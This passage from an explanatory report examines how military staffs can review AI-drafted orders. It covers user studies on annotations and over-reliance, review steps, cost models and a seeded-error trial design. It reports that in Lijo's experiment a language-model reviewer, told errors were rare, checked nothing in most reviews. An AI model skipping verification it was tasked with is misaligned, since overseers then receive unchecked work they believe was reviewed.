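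| Confidence in the edited text (1 to 7) | 4.27 | 4.05 | No |
| Usability | 5.05 | 4.48 | Yes |
| Mental workload | 4.10 | 4.12 | No |
| Clicks | 8.26 | 12.47 | No |

The drop in trust was 0.54 points. With so few participants, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 1.0.

### Actual reliance

Participants trusted the model less with PaperTrail, but they did not change significantly more of its text. Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured reliance by counting the words a participant added, deleted or replaced. They divided this count by the length of the longer version, ignoring common words such as "the", and subtracted the result from 1. A participant who replaced 50 words of a 200-word draft would score 0.75, and one who changed nothing would score 1.

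This score cannot distinguish careful readers from careless ones, because someone who verified every sentence and found no errors would score 1, the same as someone who read nothing. The researchers did not score the quality of the edited texts, so the experiment does not show whether PaperTrail helped people find errors. The published comparison does not cover time either.

Participants had little opportunity to act on their doubts. The researchers advised them to spend about 20 minutes on each task. The chatbot answered prepared questions at once but took about 90 seconds to answer a new one. More than half the participants mentioned the lack of time, and one wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint." Others found the screen cluttered.

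PaperTrail's own annotations were imperfect too. The researchers tested its method of extracting claims on two collections of scientific text.

| Who had marked the claims | Share of marked claims the method found | Share of extracted claims that matched a marked one |
|---|---|---|
| Human annotators | 88% | 63% |
| An older language model | 62% | 69% |

Martin-Boyle and colleagues attribute most of the mismatches to finer sentence splitting and mistakes in the older model's labels. Even so, a participant who saw a claim marked as unsupported could not easily tell whether the model had made an error or the software had missed the evidence.

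The results also exclude some of the people who used the annotations least. The researchers removed 12 of the 38 participants because they had rushed through without using the system, typed gibberish, or reported that delays kept them from engaging with the information. They chose whom to exclude without looking at the trust or reliance scores, which is good practice when testing an interface. But a headquarters can't exclude officers who skip the annotations, and their approval counts as much as anyone else's.

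Sources also changed people's behaviour in a 2025 study by Kim and colleagues (not the team that measured correlated errors between models), as summarised by Martin-Boyle and colleagues. Explanations generally made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources that people could verify reduced reliance on wrong answers and supported reliance on right ones. People also took contradictions within an answer as a sign that it might be unreliable.

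The difference between explanations and sources may account for the result with highlights. A model that has made a mistake can write an explanation that fits the mistake, but it cannot change the engineer record on Bridge 4. The highlights in the student experiment were closer to an explanation, because they showed how the model connected its answer to the question.

Experiments with signs of uncertainty have had mixed results. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite one recent laboratory study where these signs reduced over-reliance and another where highlighting the model's confidence helped people catch errors. They also describe *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2025), by Bo, Wan and Anderson, which compared several methods. Marking uncertain words and withholding the direct answer both reduced over-reliance but often slowed people down. Neither reliably improved appropriate reliance, meaning accepting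 right answers and rejecting wrong ones. A simple disclaimer that stayed on the screen could also be effective.

Putting a warning on every claim is an easy way to reduce reliance, but it does not show a reviewer where to start. Neither does putting the same confidence figure on every claim.

### Why the results differ

An annotation exposes an error only if the reader checks it and finds something that conflicts with the claim. The experiments differed in how much work checking took, what the reader found, and whether the reader had time and a reason to check.

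| Study | Work needed to follow the annotation | What the reader found | Time and reason to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slobodkin and colleagues | Read a short passage | Source text, usually supporting the sentence | Checking was the paid task |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Glance at the highlighted facts | Facts from the question, even when the answer was wrong | Judging the answer was the task, with a two-minute limit |
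| Ding and colleagues | Point at a number, then open a web page | A related page or a random one | Nothing depended on the answer |
| Martin-Boyle and colleagues | Question a chatbot and read several panels | Matching claims, with some matches missing | About 20 minutes, with unfamiliar papers |

Annotations that are easy to follow don't necessarily help reviewers catch errors. Students caught fewer errors with the highlights, even though the highlights took almost no work to follow. Two examples from Nguyen and colleagues show how this can happen.

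One question was how many field goals a kicker had made in the last quarter of an American football game. The passage described three, but the model highlighted only two and answered "two". Everything it had highlighted was true, so a reader who checked the highlights would have found no fault, and the unhighlighted text would have looked less important. The same could happen if a model highlighted the 1800 report of an enemy company at Bridge 4 but not the 2130 message that the company had left.

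In the other example, the model used the right numbers but calculated 17 × 241 as 4,100 instead of 4,097. Comparing the highlighted numbers with the question would not have revealed the error. Checking the distance and speed listed beside S3 could miss a calculation error in the same way.

Citations that nobody opens must create trust in some way other than being checked. Ding and colleagues suggest "social proof", the tendency to take other people's support as evidence. Just seeing a citation number gives readers the impression that someone besides the model stands behind the claim. Being able to check may also reassure readers, if they assume that nobody would attach a source that is so easy to look up and find wrong.

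Tools that flag errors can cause another kind of over-trust. Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest that some participants may have left the draft alone because they expected PaperTrail to alert them to problems. An officer using a staff tool might similarly assume that a claim without a warning has passed a check, although the software may only have failed to find a problem.

Martin-Boyle and colleagues also point out that people need feedback to learn when their doubts are justified. Their participants never found out whether an edit had corrected an error or introduced one. An officer who spends ten minutes confirming a correct bridge rating may conclude that checking is a waste of time, while one who leaves a wrong rating unchecked won't learn of the mistake unless somebody else notices it.

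### Differences between these readers and staff officers

None of these studies tested officers reviewing orders. Officers have some advantages over the participants. A brigade engineer may remember that Bridge 4 was shelled in May, whereas the NASA study excluded anyone who knew the papers well. Officers also have a stronger reason to check, because an error could kill people in their own brigade. The section chiefs at Fort Polk began by assuming the output was unvalidated.

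Military reviewers also have less time than the students, who judged ten answers each with up to two minutes per answer. At two minutes per claim, an order with 300 claims would take one person ten hours to check, and that person may already have been awake all night. The NASA participants' comments suggest that people under time pressure rely on the draft even when they doubt it.

The experiments also cover only some kinds of statement in an order. The clearest measurements are for statements that a reader could check against a source or a calculation, such as S1, S2 and S3. They do not show whether a reviewer who reads "confidence: low" beside S4 examines the evidence more closely, or whether labelling S5 as an assumption leads anyone to ask what happens if the bridge is down.

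Finally, each participant worked alone, while several people handle an order. An executive officer who sees a citation beside the bridge rating may assume that the engineer has already opened the cited source. The engineer may leave that check to the executive officer, knowing that he will read the whole order.

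## Running the review and measuring whether it costs less

If the executive officer and the engineer each expect the other to open the source for the bridge rating, nobody opens it. A headquarters can prevent this by dividing the review into steps and making one named officer responsible for each. The evidence so far, most of it from other fields, supports this order:

1. Clear the failures that the machine checks have reported.
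2. Read the plan for sense, with the annotations hidden.
3. Review the assumptions.
4. Open the sources for the claims that tasks depend on.
5. Check a random sample of the remaining claims.
6. Record who checked what.

### Reasons for and against each step

Reviewers handle machine-check failures first because correcting them changes the text. An officer who judges the plan while the battalion's arrival time is still wrong will have to judge it again. The checks also take little staff time. The tool in *RefVerifier* (2026) took a median of 11 minutes to compare a scientific manuscript's claims, typically about 60, with its references, and officers can do other work while such a program runs.

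*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) simulates a similar choice in US food aid, where staff recheck applications before paying benefits. Under one method, staff search the cases that a statistical model rates riskiest. Under the other, they first check discrepancies flagged by AI, then search the riskiest of the remaining cases. Searching by risk alone cost about seven times as much. But the flagging system is hypothetical, and the result rests on assumed figures. Staff are assumed to need five minutes to check a flag and ten to search a case, and to succeed 80 per cent of the time with flags and 50 per cent with searches.

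Flags can also waste time. *HALLMARK* (2026) concludes that checking citations with a language model is worthwhile mainly where errors are common or where people filter out the false alarms afterwards. The staff should therefore start with wrong names, impossible times and failed calculations. They can leave citations that a second model has flagged until officers open the sources.

Hiding the annotations during the first reading protects the reader's own judgement. In Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), *First Impressions*, 278 people rated products after seeing an AI summary and customer reviews in either order. The summaries influenced the ratings more when they came first, while the reviews had a similar influence in either position. Rating products is very different from staff work, but an officer who sees "B2, three sources" before reading a sentence may be slower to ask whether the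 sentence makes sense.

The draft also creates a first impression. To limit this, the reader can read the division's order before the draft and list the tasks it gives the brigade. The list also helps the reader find omissions, which annotations cannot reveal because they are attached only to existing text. *From Process to Evidence* (2026), on legal drafting, argues that the only way to find an omission is to redo the work.

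Language models are poor at noticing omissions too. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) gave models pairs of medical notes, one of them flawed. The models scored the flawed note lower 79 to 94 per cent of the time when a fact had been added or altered, but only 50 to 63 per cent of the time when a fact was missing. Guessing would give 50 per cent. Detection improved when the software first listed the facts from the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, but the better of two versions still caught only 37 per cent of the notes with omissions. An officer can use the same method by listing the division's tasks and looking for each one in the draft. If the drafting model writes the list instead, it may omit the same task from both the list and the draft.

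The staff reviews assumptions before sources because one bad assumption can cancel several tasks, and nobody then has to check the claims behind those tasks. But reviewing assumptions requires the officers who devised the plan, who are usually the busiest, and it has no natural end. They could spend the whole hour of the review discussing whether the enemy will leave, and leave a wrong grid reference in the order. A fixed limit on this step, such as 30 minutes, leaves time to check sources.

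Officers then open the sources for claims that tasks depend on, because errors in these claims send units to the wrong place or at the wrong time. The record of which tasks depend on which claims may be incomplete, as with the fuel trucks on Route Blue, so each section chief should also say which facts their section's tasks depend on.

A random sample of the other claims can reveal errors where nobody expected them. Software should pick the sample, since a tired reviewer will tend to pick claims that are easy to check. A small sample with no errors proves little. If 23 of the 80 remaining claims were wrong, a random sample of eight would still contain no errors about 6 per cent of the time. Finding an error is more informative, and the staff should then check every claim of the same kind or from the same source.

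A staff might want to stop checking some kinds of claim altogether. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) estimates that a reviewer needs about 3/q checks without an error to be 95 per cent confident that the error rate is below q. For a limit of 1 per cent, that is about 300 claims, which a brigade would have to collect over several orders. The brigade should restart the count when it changes the drafting model.

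Software should log which sources each officer opened during the review, because people's own accounts may be unreliable. In a survey of researchers in *GhostCite* (2026), about 87 per cent said they verified references from AI, but about 42 per cent admitted to risky practices, which Rao and colleagues describe as copying reference entries without checking them. However, if commanders judge reviewers by the log, some will click through the sources without reading them.

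### A cost comparison with invented figures

The comparison below uses only invented figures and assumes an order with 120 claims. Without links, the reviewer needs three minutes to find and check each source. With links, each check takes one minute, but 15 per cent of the links fail, and the reviewer then has to search by hand.

| Part of the review | Without links | With links |
|---|---|---|
| Check the sources of 120 claims | 360 minutes | 120 minutes |
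| Review the assumptions | Not done | 30 minutes |
| Search by hand for 18 failed links | Not needed | 54 minutes |
| Total | 360 minutes | 204 minutes |

The links save 156 minutes, or 43 per cent. If a share f of the links fails, the total is 150 + 360f minutes. This reaches 360 minutes, the time needed without links, when f is about 58 per cent. Above that, the reviewer would be faster without links.

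Real failure rates could be close to that. In tests by Onweller and colleagues, the cited web page failed to support the claim in 23 to 61 per cent of cases, depending on the model. The review would take 233 minutes at 23 per cent and 370 minutes at 61 per cent. Citations to a headquarters' own documents may fail more or less often.

The time per link matters just as much. If each check takes 90 seconds instead of 60, the total rises to 264 minutes, the saving falls to 27 per cent, and the break-even failure rate drops to 42 per cent. The annotated review saves less time on short orders because reviewing the assumptions takes 30 minutes regardless of the number of claims. With fewer than 20 claims, it would be slower than the unaided review, though the unaided review leaves out the work on assumptions.

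The calculation also assumes that the reviewer opens every link and notices every failure. Suppose six of the 120 claims are wrong and the reviewer opens a random 10 per cent of the links. On average, he will check 0.6 of the wrong claims and miss the other 5.4. In slightly more than half of such reviews, he will miss all six.

This review takes about 17 minutes, including one or two searches for failed links. That is 95 per cent less than 360 minutes, but the links account for only 19 minutes of the saving. The other 324 come from checking fewer claims, since a reviewer without links could check a random 12 in 36 minutes and catch just as many errors.

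Lijo makes the same point with two analysts who receive a draft with two wrong figures. One checks it, corrects both figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other likes the draft and finishes in six minutes, leaving the corrections to whoever finds the errors later.

Staffs must therefore compare review methods by how long each takes to find the same number of errors, for example five of the six. In Lijo's model of checking, the chance of finding an error within V minutes is 1 − e^(−V/κ), where κ is the average time to find it. Reaching a 90 per cent chance takes 2.3κ minutes, so links that halve κ also halve that time.

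In the model, more review time always helps, but this may not hold for convincing citations. A reviewer who has accepted the entry for Bridge 14 as proof of what Bridge 4 can carry may never go back to it. Extra time then cannot bring the two methods to the same number of errors, and someone has to decide how much saved time would justify a missed error. Lijo divides the minutes saved by the extra errors missed. If the annotated review saved 156 minutes but missed two more errors, it would be worthwhile only if each error took less than 78 minutes to put right. The harm from an error that puts a tank in the river far outweighs 78 minutes of saved time.

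### A trial with seeded errors

A headquarters needs its own figures on the work of reviewing drafts, because it will find few elsewhere. Even in medicine, where many clinicians use AI to draft notes, the research review *For the record* found that few studies measure the work of editing the drafts.

The staff can get its figures by planting known mistakes, called seeded errors, in old exercise orders and asking officers to review the orders. It prepares two versions of each order, identical except that only one has annotations. The table shows the kinds of error the staff should plant.

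| Seeded error | Example | Annotation beside it |
|---|---|---|
| A fact that its source contradicts | Bridge 4 carries 60 tonnes, but the record gives 50 | A link to the correct entry |
| A wrong fact with a convincing citation | Bridge 4 carries 60 tonnes | A link to the entry for Bridge 14, which gives 60 |
| A wrong calculation | 38 km at 24 km/h takes 65 minutes | The correct distance and speed |
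| A missing task | The draft leaves out the division's order to guard the bridge | None |
| An assumption written as a fact | The enemy company will have left by 0500 | A link to the intercepted order |

Missing tasks belong in the trial because they are easy to overlook. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. Together the systems caught 93, and all seven they missed were omissions.

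The errors should also vary in how hard they are to spot. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found that detection mostly rose as errors went from subtle to blatant. If every seeded error is blatant, officers will find nearly all of them in both versions, and the trial won't show any difference.

Each officer reviews eight orders, four with annotations and four without, and never sees the same order twice. The staff randomly assigns which version each officer gets and in what sequence. Every review has the same time limit, set to match a real planning cycle, because pathologists in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) relied more on AI advice under time pressure. Software records when the officer reports each error, so the staff can compare how many errors officers find within the limit and how long they take to find the same number. The person scoring the reviews should not know which version the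 officer had, and should count the correct claims that officers rejected.

Officers should not know how many errors to expect. In Lijo's experiment, a language model reviewed drafts, 30 per cent of which contained a wrong figure. No wrong figure got through when Lijo told the model the true rate. When told the rate was 3 per cent, the model checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5 per cent of the finished briefs contained a wrong figure. People also tend to miss things that are rare, so an order with many errors would make reviewers look better than they are. An average of five errors per order, with no errors in some orders, is a reasonable compromise.

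The number of errors needed depends on the size of the difference the staff wants to detect. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the standard formula for comparing two proportions:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The first two numbers correspond to a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real difference. To detect a rise from 60 to 75 per cent in the share of errors found, n must be about 150 per condition. Here n is the number of times an officer meets a seeded error, so eight officers who each meet 20 errors in each condition would be enough.

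This holds only if the results are independent, and results from the same person are not. An officer who has been awake all night may miss most of his 20 errors, while an experienced engineer may find nearly all of hers. Twenty results from one officer therefore contain less information than one result from each of 20 officers. To allow for this, statisticians multiply n by 1 + (m − 1) × ICC, where m is the number of results per person and ICC, the intra-cluster correlation, measures how alike one person's results are. With 20 results each and an ICC of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the trial needs about 293 errors per condition, or 15 officers instead of eight. With an ICC of 0.2, it needs 36 officers.

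Each officer reviews both versions, so differences in general skill partly cancel out, which should bring the required sample size back down. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* notes that such crossover designs have their own sample-size multipliers and that small trials need extra care.

Results also cluster by order, because an error that is easy for one officer to find is probably easy for the others. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, shows this effect in a test of AI code review. Each method searched eight cases for planted defects, three times each. One method succeeded in 22 of 24 attempts and another in 14. If the attempts were independent, the probability of a gap that large arising by chance would be 0.017. When Kwon treated the eight cases, rather than the 24 attempts,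 as the units of analysis, the probability rose to 0.0625, above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Kwon estimates that the study needed 12 to 25 cases and that repeating the same eight more often would not have helped. The staff should therefore prepare more than eight orders and give different officers different sets.

The staff should score errors with convincing citations separately, because an overall gain could hide a loss on these errors. The sample needs to include enough of them to give a clear answer.

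Seeded errors may be easier to find than a model's natural mistakes, so the staff should use real mistakes from earlier drafts where it can. Even a large trial cannot show whether annotations help an officer recognise a poor judgement in S4, because it covers only errors with a known answer. Plans raise the same difficulty because a failed plan may still have been the best one available, as Pfaff (2026) points out in *Fighting with Data*.

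### Costs outside the review

An annotation can make an order harder to distribute. Under ODNI's *ICD 710*, people who write from classified intelligence consult the source documents and classification guides to set the markings on the new text. The sentence "The enemy will probably withdraw" might be suitable for every company commander. But if it links to an intercepted enemy order, it also reveals that the brigade is listening to the enemy's radio, and the whole document may need a higher classification.

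Allies may not be allowed to see the source. An archived Defense Department *NOFORN pamphlet* says that intelligence marked NOFORN may not go to foreign governments or coalition partners in any form without approval. Intelligence without such a restriction is not necessarily cleared for release either. ODNI's *ICPG 710.2* requires a RELIDO marking when a new classified product uses unmarked intelligence from an earlier one, but says that this marking alone is not a decision to release anything.

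The brigade can ask the originating agency for a tearline, a version of the intelligence with fewer restrictions and, where possible, a lower classification. ODNI's *ICD 209 Tearline Production and Dissemination* generally allows seven days for routine requests and 24 hours for urgent ones. The brigade at Fort Polk wrote each order in about 23 hours, so even an urgent reply could arrive too late.

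A separate annotation file is faster because the brigade can issue the order without source details. An older version of ODNI's *ICD 208* suggests something similar for intelligence products: a basic version at a lower classification, with notes indicating where a fuller one exists. But an allied battalion then cannot check the claims and has to rely on the brigade's review.

Annotations also take up bandwidth. Over a battalion's slow radio link of 2,400 bits a second, 120 annotations of 500 characters each would take 200 seconds to send, but a single five-megabyte drone photograph attached as a source would take more than four and a half hours. A file that contains only links to a server is small, but the links stop working when the connection does. The captains at Fort Polk advise brigades to assume that connectivity will fail. A brigade can prepare by sending the short source passages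 for the most important claims in advance.

Upkeep may take the most time over a long operation. The captains' Modern War Institute article describes how every refinement of a plan leads to changes in timelines, tasks, matrices and rehearsal materials. Annotations must be updated too. If a fragmentary order changes 12 claims, an officer working without links needs three minutes to check each one, or 36 minutes in total. With links, each claim takes one minute, but if another 24 annotations refer to those claims and each also takes a minute, the total is again 36 minutes. The officer has checked 24 places that a review without links would have skipped, but has saved no time. If the staff cannot spare the time to check the 24 annotations, it should remove them, because a reader cannot tell an outdated annotation from a current one.
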